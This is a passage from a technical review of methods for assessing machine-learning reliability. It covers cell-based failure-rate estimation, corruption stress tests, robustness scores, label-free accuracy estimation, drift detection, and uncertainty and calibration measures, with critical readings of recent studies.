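Dong and colleagues first tried the procedure on artificial data consisting of points in a square, each with one of two labels. They based the cell width of 0.004 on the distance between points with different labels, which gave 62,500 cells (250 × 250). The estimated failure rate was 0.49%, but the model had failed on 1.8% of the test points. The procedure assumes that the data follow the operational profile, so the two figures should roughly agree.

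Part of the gap may come from how the procedure labels cells. A cell that contains labelled data takes its label from them, and a cell with conflicting labels counts as failing completely. Most cells contain no data, so the procedure uses the majority vote of the model's own predictions as the true label. If the model is wrong throughout such a cell, this label is wrong too, and the cell's failure share comes out as zero. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that this is a strong assumption where the model performs very badly and suggest paying people to label such regions, but those are the regions a safety assessment needs to find.

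The reported upper bound for this example is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate. The figures are consistent only if the column headed "variance" contains standard errors. If it contains variances, the paper's formula gives a bound of about 0.88%, which is still less than half the test error.

### Images, cell size and vehicles

Images have too many dimensions for a complete division into cells. Splitting each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit into just two ranges would give about $10^{236}$ cells. Dong and colleagues instead evaluate a sample of cells centred on images from the dataset. They estimate each cell's failure share with multilevel splitting, then average the shares, weighting each by how common the cell's central image is. To estimate how common an image is, they first compress it to 8 or 16 numbers with another neural network. At 6.7 seconds per cell, the 25,000 cells they evaluated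 for CIFAR-10 would take a single machine about 47 hours.

| Dataset and training | Error on unaltered test images | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 2.4% | 0.05% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.1% | 0.02% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 8.5% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.3% | 9.7% |

Adversarial training lowered the estimate on both datasets, even though it nearly doubled the error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. However, the estimates are hard to accept as absolute failure rates. The MNIST estimate for the standard model is about a fiftieth of that model's test error. Without the weights, the average over cells was higher than the test error, so the weighting accounts for the whole reduction. If the collected images follow the operational profile, common kinds of image already appear more often among them, so weighting by how common they are may count frequency twice.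 Common images are probably also easier to classify, so this would lower the estimate.

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model also has an estimated failure rate well below its test error. Many of the cells seem to be centred on training images, of which the model misclassifies only 0.13%.

The high figure for the standard CIFAR-10 model has a different cause. Its cells allow changes of up to 0.1 per pixel value, or about 25 brightness levels, and the procedure treats all such changes as equally likely. In *PRBench*, uniform noise of that strength changed 38% of a standard model's correct answers, so a rate near 31.5% is unsurprising. But few cameras produce noise like that. The cell size depends on the distance between differently labelled images, not on how much noise occurs in use.

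Dong and colleagues found that the estimated reliability of CORONET, a medical tool that helps decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19, fell as they enlarged the cells. In principle, cell size should not affect the estimate, because the products add up to the same failure rate however one divides the space. Such a change is a sign that inputs in use are not spread evenly within the cells. For the same tool, the procedure agreed with a plain estimate from 100,000 random samples, which supports the calculation but does not test the assumptions about labels and noise that both estimates share.

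Two case studies on vehicles suggest that the procedure is more useful for comparing models than for stating a failure rate. For a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six kinds of object, adversarial training reduced the estimated failure rate but also lowered average precision, a standard score for object detectors, from 0.92 to 0.85. For a real ground vehicle that had to recognise five traffic signs, it lowered average precision from 0.99 to 0.80 overall and from 0.99 to 0.52 for the one-way sign. According to the assessment, adversarial training could make this second detector less reliable, because the gain in robustness did not make up for the signs it no longer recognised.

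## Measuring how performance degrades when conditions change

A stress test measures how a larger change in conditions, such as fog or an ageing sensor, affects a model's performance. Testers increase the change in steps and measure performance at each step. A pedestrian detector might find 99% of pedestrians in clear air, 97% in light fog and 70% in dense fog. An engineer can plot these figures against fog density to get a degradation curve and find the point where the detector stops meeting its requirement.

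### Building a stress test

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test whose design later benchmarks followed. They applied 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images. Each kind has five severity levels, giving 75 altered versions of the test. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, so that the test would measure performance on changes the model had not been trained on.

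The severity levels are settings in an image-processing program and have no common unit. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) added six new sensor and transmission faults and tried to put them on the ImageNet-C scale. Before testing any model, the researchers measured how similar 500 clean images from each dataset were to their corrupted versions, and adjusted the settings until similarity fell steadily from level 1 to level 5. Level 5 of the new faults was still often harsher than level 5 of the old ones.

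Image alterations that look similarly severe can affect a model very differently. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under 133 kinds and levels of alteration. On one set of questions, a strong reduction in brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, while the mildest level of a frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1 points. A claim that a model is "robust up to level 3" therefore means little unless it names the alteration. Physical units, such as metres of visibility or months since training, make a better scale than numbered levels where they exist.

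The original answers also have to remain correct after the change. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out the highest severity of ImageNet-C because the corruption often hides the object that the model is supposed to recognise. Saxena and colleagues found that turning images upside down reduced scores more than 39 of 42 strong corruptions did, and that inverting the colours reduced them by 10.1 points. But they scored the models against the original answers. These alterations change the right answer to some questions, such as what colour a car is or which of two objects is higher, so some of the recorded failures may be mistakes in the test. Testers can check for this by having people answer a sample of the questions using the altered images.

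A safety test should still include images that even people cannot read, because a pedestrian hidden by fog is still in the road. Testers can count these images separately and might require the detector to report that visibility is too poor for detection.

Some changes are hard to imitate at all. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that a set of simple image perturbations often cannot describe a real change such as different weather. The alternative is to collect data under the new conditions, as the makers of WILDS, a collection of datasets from 2021, did. Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, used three of them:

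| Dataset | Task | Change between training and test |
|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Name one of 182 animal species | Different wildlife cameras |
| FMoW | Name one of 62 land uses in a satellite image | Training images from before 2013, test images from 2016 onwards |
| Camelyon17 | Find breast cancer in lymph node tissue | A hospital that supplied no training images |

A natural change of this kind is realistic, but its severity cannot be adjusted, and it usually alters several things at once. A new hospital may have a different scanner, different stains and different patients, so a drop in accuracy could come from any of them. Synthetic corruptions isolate the cause but may not resemble any data the model will receive in use. One kind of test is also a poor substitute for the other. When Corso and colleagues compared accuracy on two natural changes and one mild synthetic one, the three accuracies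 correlated less with each other than with accuracy on ordinary test data.

ImageNet-C has become less useful for ranking newer models. *LAION-C* (2025) reports that their average accuracy on it now stays close to or above 60%, and offers harsher distortions on which the same models do much worse and their scores differ more. An engineer whose cameras have to work in ordinary fog has no reason to switch from ImageNet-C.

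### Scores that disagree

Let $A_0$ be a model's accuracy on clean data and $A_1$ its accuracy after the change. The absolute drop is $A_0-A_1$. The retained-accuracy ratio, which Corso and colleagues use, is $A_1/A_0$.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to average over corruptions of unequal difficulty, so they divided by the failures of a reference model, the early image network AlexNet. If $E_{s,c}$ is the model's error rate under corruption $c$ at severity $s$, its corruption error is

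$$\mathrm{CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}}.$$

The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. A relative version first subtracts each model's clean error, so it compares losses instead of failures:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c=\frac{\sum_{s}(E_{s,c}-E_{\text{clean}})}{\sum_{s}(E^{\text{ref}}_{s,c}-E^{\text{ref}}_{\text{clean}})}.$$

A model's effective robustness is its accuracy after a change in conditions, $A_1$, minus the accuracy predicted from its clean accuracy, $A_0$. Researchers make this prediction by plotting $A_1$ against $A_0$ for many models and fitting a line.

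These scores can rank the same two models in opposite orders. In the table, model A falls from 90% to 81% and model B from 60% to 57%. The reference model falls from 55% to 40%. The fitted line predicts 78% for A and 57% for B.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate after the change | 19% | 43% | How often will the model fail in this condition? |
| Absolute drop | 9 points | 3 points | How many failures does the change add per 100 inputs? |
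| Retained accuracy | 90% | 95% | What share of its accuracy does the model keep? |
| Corruption error | 0.32 | 0.72 | How often does it fail, compared with the reference? |
| Relative corruption error | 0.60 | 0.20 | How much does it lose, compared with the reference? |
| Effective robustness | +3 points | 0 points | Does it do better than its clean accuracy predicts? |

Model B keeps more of its accuracy than model A but still fails more than twice as often, so A is normally the better choice for use in this condition. The drop in A's accuracy still matters to a safety engineer who has set a risk budget from A's clean failure rate of 10%, because the change nearly doubles A's failures and the budget no longer holds.

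The disagreement also shows up in real results. Between AlexNet and the later ResNet-50, the clean error rate fell 45%, from 43.5% to 23.9%, while the mean corruption error fell only 23%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in relative corruption error over the same period, so the newer networks failed less often on corrupted images mainly because they failed less often on all images.

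Effective robustness is measured against a trend line relating models' ordinary accuracy to their accuracy under changed conditions, and such a trend doesn't always exist. Corso and colleagues saw a clear linear trend on iWildCam and FMoW, but on Camelyon17, models with similar ordinary accuracy varied widely in accuracy at the new hospitals, so a prediction from ordinary accuracy would mean little there.

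Retained accuracy has another weakness when a model can answer some questions without the image. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran every model with the images removed. Their relative corruption error is the drop in accuracy divided by the accuracy the model gains from the image. Despite its name, it is a different quantity from the one above.

For a multiple-choice test, the score a model gets without the input seems a better zero point than 0% when measuring the effect of corruption. Qwen3-VL-4B, for example, answered 31.5% of the questions in a hard academic test correctly with clean images, 24.4% with no images and 24.1% under the worst image corruption. It kept 77% of its accuracy under that corruption but lost the whole benefit of the images. On an easier test that depended more on the images, the same model kept only 70% of its accuracy under the worst corruption but still had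 almost half the benefit.

### Clean accuracy as a guide to robustness

*A Standardized Framework for Machine Learning in Power System Protection* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) shows why engineers have to measure degradation instead of inferring it from results on clean data. The study tested models for protective relays, the devices that disconnect a power line after a short circuit. The models had to identify the type of fault and its location along the line from 20 milliseconds of current and voltage readings. The data came from 9,022 simulated episodes on one 90-kilovolt double line.

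The team used clean readings to train a small neural network and a gradient-boosting model, which combines many decision trees. It then disturbed only the test readings by adding random noise, clipping the peaks of the current to imitate an overloaded sensor, and shifting the relays' clocks relative to each other. The table gives the average location error as a percentage of the line's length. The fault-type score is macro-F1, which gives rare and common fault types equal weight and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

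| Test readings | Location error: network | Location error: boosting | Fault type: network | Fault type: boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.20 | 14.78 | 0.991 | 0.745 |
| Strong noise | 12.55 | 15.75 | 0.982 | 0.274 |
| Peaks clipped to 50% | 15.91 | 17.44 | 0.982 | 0.682 |
| Peaks clipped to 30% | 24.36 | 20.56 | 0.959 | 0.534 |
| Clocks shifted by up to 4 samples | 15.06 | 15.28 | 0.983 | 0.682 |

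The network located faults more accurately than the boosting model on clean data, but it degraded more. Under the heaviest clipping, its error grew by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.4 for the boosting model. The network was also better at naming fault types on clean data, and on that task it was by far the more robust. Oelhaf and colleagues conclude that clean performance does not determine robustness. Two models are enough to show that the better model on clean data is not always the more robust one, but not how often this happens. The boosting model's poor scores may also be partly due to its setup, since taking the readings at wider intervals raised its clean fault-type score by more than 0.22.

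The network is the more "fragile" of the two locators, but its error is lower in every row except the one with the heaviest clipping. In the clock-shift row, the two errors are nearly equal. The error curves cross somewhere between 50% and 30% clipping, so a utility whose sensors rarely clip that much should still prefer the network.

### Composite scores

Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, ran a similar test on seven vision-language models, using chemistry and mathematics questions. They blurred, cropped and rotated the images and reduced their contrast, each at four severities. On one chemistry set, GPT-4.1 and InternVL2.5-8B both answered 85.1% of the clean questions correctly. Under corruption, their average accuracy fell to 80.3% and 84.0%, respectively. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 94 questions, so the gap between the two models would average fewer than four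 questions per condition.

*BRUCE* also averages four measurements, with equal weights, into a Robustness Corruption Index, where lower is better. The four are the relative loss of accuracy, the change in calibration error, the loss of variety in the answers, and a weighted rate at which right answers become wrong. The first and last overlap, because accuracy falls when right answers become wrong, so the index partly counts the same problem twice.

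Some of the results are hard to interpret. On the same chemistry set, LLaVA-NeXT scored 39.4% with clean images and averaged 39.4% with corrupted ones, yet its index was 0.182. GPT-4.1 lost almost five points but had a better (lower) index, 0.100. On a harder chemistry set, Claude Opus 4.7 got every question wrong with clean images. The first term of the index divides by clean accuracy, so it is undefined here, but the table still lists an index of 0.298. When a model provides no confidence scores, the index averages the other three terms. If those are all 0.30 and the calibration term would have been 0.02, the index is 0.30 without confidence scores and 0.23 with them.

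Rehman and Shafique defend equal weights by arguing that no theory supports any others, and report that alternative weightings gave scores that correlated with theirs at about 0.95 to 0.99. This suggests that the broad pattern holds, but two models with similar scores can still switch ranks when the weights change. Suppose one model scores 0.20 for lost accuracy and 0.05 for lost variety, and another scores 0.10 and 0.20. The first is better if the two terms count equally (0.125 against 0.15) and worse if accuracy counts for 80% (0.17 against 0.12).

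Corso and colleagues average five properties into a "holistic reliability" score, again with equal weights. They say that the weights should depend on the application and that the average loses detail. Their average of the accuracy a model retains under several changes can also hide a dangerous drop under one of them. A model that keeps 100%, 100% and 40% of its accuracy under three changes gets the same score as one that keeps 80% under each.

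Weights for averaging results across conditions are easier to defend when they represent something measurable. The National Academies propose benchmarks that divide a task into scenarios and state how severe the harm could be in each. Engineers could then weight failures in fog by how often fog occurs and how much harm a miss would do, and add up the weighted failures across conditions to estimate risk. Without such information, a separate curve for each condition is more useful than an average.

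### Estimating accuracy without labels

A stress test covers only the changes that testers thought of. Once a model is in use, inputs arrive without correct answers, and labelling them is slow and expensive. Several methods are designed to estimate accuracy from the unlabelled inputs alone.

The simplest way to estimate a model's accuracy under new conditions without labelled data is to average its confidence scores. An average of 0.85 gives an estimated accuracy of 85%. This works only if the scores are calibrated under the new conditions, and they often are not. In *On The Reliability Of Machine Learning Applications In Manufacturing Environments*, Jourdan, Sen and colleagues (2021) trained seven kinds of classifier to identify gases from 16 sensors, using data from the first 10 months of a 36-month recording. All seven were well calibrated on held-out data from those 10 months. Over the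 next 26 months, as the sensors aged and conditions changed, every classifier became much less accurate and much less well calibrated. Random forests, which average many decision trees, deteriorated least.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, replace the average with a threshold. Their method, average thresholded confidence, needs one labelled set from the original conditions, and works like this:

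1. Run the model on 1,000 labelled images from the original conditions. Suppose it gets 100 wrong.
2. Find the confidence level that exactly 100 of the images fall below, say 0.62. These need not be the same 100 images.
3. Run the model on 5,000 unlabelled images from the new conditions and count those below 0.62. If there are 1,100, the estimated error rate is 1,100/5,000, or 22%.

In symbols, with $s(x)$ for the model's confidence on input $x$, the threshold $t$ satisfies

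$$P_{\text{old}}\bigl(s(x)<t\bigr)=\lambda_{\text{old}},\qquad\text{and the estimate is}\qquad \hat\lambda_{\text{new}}=P_{\text{new}}\bigl(s(x)<t\bigr).$$

Overconfidence distorts this estimate less than it distorts a plain average, because the threshold makes the estimate correct at least under the original conditions. Garg and colleagues tested the method on image corruptions, newly collected datasets and several WILDS tasks, and their accuracy estimates were two to four times more precise than those of earlier methods.

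One threshold for all classes can still mislead when some classes are rare. A program that marks brain lesions in a scan could label every pixel healthy and be right on nearly all of them. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust the confidence scores separately for each class, which also lets them estimate the share of lesions that the program finds. They tested their tool in 6,572 settings, most of which involved changes in how images were acquired. Compared with the best earlier methods, it reduced the estimation error by 43% for real-world classification tasks and by more than half for marking regions in images.

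A different approach compares the predictions of two models. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) lists work on disagreement going back to 2004. When a question has one right answer and two models answer it differently, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 12% of inputs, their error rates must add up to at least 12%, so their average error rate is at least 6%. Disagreement doesn't set an upper limit on error, because both models can make the same mistakes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the two approaches. It merges the predictions of two models into a substitute for the missing labels, then uses labelled data from the original conditions to set a threshold that corrects for the substitute's errors.

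### The change that no unlabelled method can see

All of these methods fail if the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. For example, a factory might use a model to inspect photographs of metal parts and accept those with scratches shorter than 2 millimetres. The model is wrong on 10% of parts. A customer then tightens the limit to 1 millimetre. The mix of parts stays the same, and the model returns the same outputs with the same confidence, so the thresholded estimate stays at 10%. But 15% of the parts have scratches between 1 and 2 millimetres. The model was right to accept these under the old limit but is wrong to accept them under the new one, so its true error rate rises to 25%.

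The unlabelled data are identical before and after the customer's decision, so any method that uses only those data must give the same estimate both times, even though the true error rates differ. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that, if the classifier can be any function, its accuracy under new conditions can be worked out only if the old labelled data, the new inputs and any assumptions about the change together determine how answers now depend on inputs.

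Even when the inputs visibly change, the change alone may not show whether a model's error rate has risen. Suppose a model diagnoses flu in everyone who coughs. At first, 20% of patients have flu, and 80% of those with flu cough, as do 20% of the others. This means 32% of patients cough, and the model is wrong on 20% of patients. Later, 50% of patients cough. If this is because flu has become more common and causes the same symptoms as before, half the patients now have flu and the error rate is still 20%. If coughing has become more common for some other reason, and the chance of having flu is unchanged both for patients who cough and for those who don't, the error rate rises to about 28%.

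Engineers could correct the old results by reweighting them by disease under the first explanation or by symptom under the second. To choose the right correction, they need to know what changed or test some patients for flu, because the rate of coughing alone doesn't distinguish the two explanations.

### Detecting drift and measuring its harm

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives. A drift detector compares recent inputs or outputs with earlier ones and raises an alarm when they differ by more than chance would explain, but it does not measure how much the model's error rate has changed.

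*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports results on both detecting shifted data and predicting accuracy loss. The researchers set an alarm's threshold on some image corruptions and tested it on others. With the model's highest class probability as the signal, the alarm reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on shifted and unshifted data) of 0.94. Other signals reached between 0.72 and 0.91. However, a measure of consistency on clean data did not predict how much accuracy the models would lose, with a rank correlation of 0.09. The reported p-value of 0.78 implies about a dozen runs, so a moderate relation could have gone undetected.

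Inputs can drift a long way with little harm to a model's performance. Oelhaf and colleagues also trained their relay models on faults with low electrical resistance and tested them on faults whose resistance lay entirely above the training range. An alarm that tracked resistance would have gone off at once, but the network's location error rose only from 10.20% of the line's length in the ordinary test to 10.33%, while the boosting model's rose from 14.78% to 16.79%. A detector that monitors only inputs could not have shown that the drift was nearly harmless to one model but harmful to the other. It would also miss the problem in the factory with the stricter customer, where the harm is large even though the inputs have not drifted.

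Staff may also learn to ignore an alarm that often goes off when nothing has changed. An alarm that runs once a day and has a 6% false-alarm rate on unshifted data will go off about 22 times in a year without any drift.

Labeling parts shows whether the model has become less accurate, and a small sample is often enough. If the factory's inspectors checked 100 randomly chosen parts against the new limit, they would expect to find that the model was wrong on about 25. If its error rate were still 10%, fewer than one such sample in 50,000 would contain 25 or more errors. An alarm is a good reason to label a sample like this immediately. Since some harmful changes set off no alarm, inspectors also need to label a few parts at regular intervals and whenever someone changes the specification.

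## What a model's confidence says about its failures

Labelling a sample of outputs shows how often a model fails, but not which of the unlabelled outputs are wrong. Engineers use confidence scores to look for those errors.

### Noise in the task and gaps in knowledge

Researchers usually divide prediction uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the task. Nobody can predict a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time, however many tosses they have watched. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of drawing the ace of spades. The chance is 1 in 52 with a standard deck, but an unknown deck may have missing or duplicate cards, and each card drawn reveals more about it.

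A pedestrian detector faces both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. When annotators disagree about a figure half hidden behind a bus, the uncertainty is aleatoric, because more training images would not reveal what the bus hides. A person on a mobility scooter causes epistemic uncertainty if the training images included no scooters. In a tutorial aimed mainly at medical imaging, CREATIS-MYRIAD suggests further tests on the patient when a scan is ambiguous, and more training data when the uncertainty is epistemic.

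A common way to measure the two is to run $T$ versions of a model on the same input. Let $p_t$ be the class probabilities from version $t$ and $\bar p$ their average. The entropy $H$ measures how spread out the probabilities are, from 0 bits for a certain outcome to 1 bit for even odds between two classes. Then

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\text{disagreement between versions}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

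If two versions of the model both give "pedestrian" a probability of 50%, the formula counts the whole bit of uncertainty as aleatoric. If one gives 100% and the other 0%, the average is still 50%, but the formula counts the whole bit as epistemic.

Researchers disagree on how to interpret the second case. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) points out that epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum there if it is defined as disagreement. Another school defines it by how many explanations remain plausible, which puts it close to its minimum because only two remain.

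Young (2026) proves in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* that the formula also conflicts with the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more training data would remove. Suppose all the training images come from one scanner, and a dark spot on images from a second scanner either always means "healthy" or always means "ill". The formula counts the uncertainty about which it means as entirely epistemic. A million more images from the first scanner would not reduce that uncertainty, but a single labelled image of the spot from the second would remove it. Whether uncertainty is reducible therefore depends on which data someone can collect, and a second camera across the street would make even the figure behind the bus easy to identify.

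The two numbers are also hard to separate in practice. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 19 methods of estimating uncertainty. For the 12 that can produce both on ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two numbers was 0.78 to 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in that dataset, but the researchers estimate that this accounts for at most 0.45. *Position* (2026), a later paper on representing uncertainty, cites three studies in which aleatoric scores detected unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic ones, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The distinction helps engineers think about causes and remedies, but one overall score seems to predict failures about as well as two separate scores.

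### Where the scores come from

A classifier calculates a raw score $z_k$ for each class and usually converts these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The largest probability serves as the confidence score, without extra computation. However, the probabilities have to add up to 1 over the classes in the training data. Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani (2024), in *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, imagine showing a cactus to a classifier for cats and dogs. It might return probabilities of 15% and 85%, because it has no output for "neither". A picture of both animals might get 50% for each, even if both are clearly visible.

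An ensemble averages the probabilities from several separately trained models. Training and running five models takes five times as much computation as one. Disagreement among the models can reveal a doubtful input, but not a mistake they all share. Young also shows that disagreement can depend more on the training procedure than on the uncertainty the data leave. Under one kind of training, disagreement shrinks to zero although the real uncertainty stays the same, and under another it reflects only the size of the random initial weights.

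Bayesian methods replace each of the network's weights with a probability distribution and average the predictions over those distributions. The exact calculation is impractical for large networks, and the result depends on the prior distribution that the developers choose. Monte Carlo dropout is an approximation that takes less computation. It needs only one trained network, but it must run that network several times for each prediction, randomly switching off some of its units each time. The spread of the results depends on how many units are switched off.

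Developers can measure a language model's confidence by sampling ten answers to the same question and calculating the share that agree with the most common one. If the answers are free text, developers first have to group them by meaning. The method takes about ten times as much compute as a single answer, and a model that makes the same mistake ten times gets a perfect confidence score.

The simplest way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage along with its answer. This takes one run and works even when the provider hides the model's internal probabilities. But the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, so it may depend more on the wording of the prompt than on the chance that the answer is right.

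### Calibration and ranking

A calibrated model is right as often as its confidence scores state. The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort $n$ answers into bins by confidence, compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy, and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|.$$

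Suppose a model gives 500 answers at 95% confidence, of which 90% are right, and 500 at 60% confidence, of which 65% are right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 77.5%. But it is overconfident by 5 points on the first group and underconfident by 5 points on the second, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is $0.5\times5+0.5\times5$, or 5 points.

The Brier score needs no bins. If $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the score is the average of $(c_i-y_i)^2$, and lower is better. For an answer that has a probability $q$ of being right, the expected score is

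$$q(1-c)^2+(1-q)c^2=(c-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The first term penalizes poor calibration and is zero when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The second term is small when $q$ is near 0 or 1, so the Brier score also rewards a model for separating the answers it will get right from those it will get wrong.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

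The table applies all three measures to the same 1,000 answers, 225 of which are wrong. The last column shows how many of the wrong answers a person would find by rechecking the 500 answers with the lowest confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Wrong answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 60% | 5 points | 0.161 | 0.68 | 175 |
| Corrected to 90% and 65% | 0 | 0.159 | 0.68 | 175 |
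| 77.5% for every answer | 0 | 0.174 | 0.50 | about 112 |

A model that always states its base rate, the overall share of right answers, is perfectly calibrated. But it gives every answer the same confidence, so the person has to pick 500 at random and finds only half the mistakes. The Brier score ranks this model last, below the one with a 5-point calibration error.

Correcting the percentages in the second row did not change the ranking. Mucsányi and colleagues found the same with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one number chosen on held-out data. It greatly reduced calibration error on ImageNet but did not improve how well the network ranked right answers above wrong ones.

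A model's confidence can also rank problems usefully when its stated percentages are badly wrong. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. For the 87 problems in the main analysis, the average stated chance was 61.7%, but the model solved only nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by stating 50% every time, but its AUROC was 0.714. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70. With nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1, and several of the solved problems shared a method of proof. The stated chances look useful for deciding which problem to try first, but not for predicting how many the model will solve.

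### Errors in the calibration error

A perfectly calibrated model will almost always have an ECE above zero in a finite test. Suppose a tester sorts 200 answers into ten bins of 20. The model's confidence in each answer is very close to 90%, and each answer has a 90% chance of being right. By chance, the accuracy in a bin will differ from 90% by about 5 points on average. The ECE averages the sizes of these gaps regardless of their direction, so they do not cancel, and the model appears miscalibrated by about 5 points.

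With all 200 answers in a single bin, the average reported error would be only 1.7 points, and with 40 bins of five answers it would be about 12. Using fewer bins reduces this bias but hides real errors. In the earlier example, putting all 1,000 answers into one bin would give an ECE of zero, because the overconfidence and underconfidence cancel. Collecting more answers is the better remedy. With 20,000 answers in ten bins, the calibrated model's average reported error would be about half a point.

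Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias by simulating a calibrated model whose scores resembled those of a real image classifier. They found less bias with bins that hold equal numbers of answers than with bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. The bias can also lead developers to choose the wrong recalibration method. When Roelofs and colleagues compared three methods on each of ten networks, choosing by the usual ECE gave the best method for three networks. Choosing by their own version, which adds bins as long as accuracy keeps rising with confidence, gave the best method for seven.

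No estimator can be accurate for every possible model, because accuracy might jump up and down between neighbouring confidence levels. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) describes a method that doesn't use bins. It sorts the answers by confidence, calculates $y_i-c_i$ for each, multiplies each value by the next one in the list, and averages the products. For a calibrated model, the products average out to zero. In the 1,000-answer example they would average about 0.0025, the square of 5 points, because multiplying two gaps with the same sign gives a positive product. On average, the method never overstates the squared calibration error, and it understates it by much only if the error changes sharply from one confidence level to the next.

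### A test on medical images

Hospitals would like a confidence score to show which of a model's answers a doctor should check. Fazla, Testoni and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA*, tested whether current scores can do this. They gave 12 vision-language models 1,680 multiple-choice questions about medical images, 210 for each of eight image types, such as MRI scans and microscope slides. They sampled ten responses per question and compared eight ways of calculating uncertainty.

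The table shows five of the models and two of the methods. The first method uses the probability of the chosen option's letter, and the second uses the share of sampled answers that agree.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC: letter | AUROC: agreement | ECE: letter | ECE: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 37.2% | 0.578 | 0.508 | 55.9 | 59.4 |
| Molmo-7B | 33.9% | 0.491 | 0.549 | 33.3 | 45.1 |
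| Qwen2-VL-7B | 42.4% | 0.656 | 0.639 | 12.6 | 26.9 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 43.0% | 0.642 | 0.571 | 39.8 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 47.0% | 0.720 | 0.657 | 20.5 | 28.1 |

The letter's probability was among the best ranking methods for 11 of the 12 models, although it is also among the methods that need the least computation. Its highest AUROC was 0.72, so even at best, a randomly chosen wrong answer would outrank a randomly chosen right one more than a quarter of the time. No method was consistently the best calibrated. Several methods produce scores with no upper limit, which the team rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so their calibration errors partly reflect the rescaling. Rescaling doesn't affect the AUROC, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

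Confidence scores for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate model, were least informative on the types of image where it was least accurate. It answered 69.3% of MRI questions correctly, and its confidence scores worked best there. On endoscopy images and tissue slides, its accuracy was 32% to 34%, its calibration error was around 40 points, and no confidence method was much better than chance at ranking its correct answers above its wrong ones. With Molmo-7B, however, the probability of the answer letter tended to rank answers better on the types of image where accuracy was lower.

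The team then added "None of the options is correct" to the questions as an extra wrong option, which lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 6.8 points and hardly changed calibration. Replacing the correct option with that phrase, which made it the right answer, lowered accuracy by 12.3 to 32.7 points. Molmo-7B's accuracy fell to 1.6%. Uncertainty rarely rose to match, so calibration error increased for every model and method, in some cases by more than 30 points. A doctor checking the confidence scores would have had little warning that the right diagnosis was missing from the list.

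Uncertainty on the original question gave some indication of which right answers would become wrong after the change. For Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the letter's probability predicted these flips with an AUROC of 0.80 when the phrase was an extra option and 0.65 when it replaced the correct one. According to the paper's abstract, uncertainty "reliably anticipates" such failures, but according to its results section, the signal is too weak and inconsistent to predict individual flips, which fits the AUROC of 0.65 better.

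### Confidence on corrupted images

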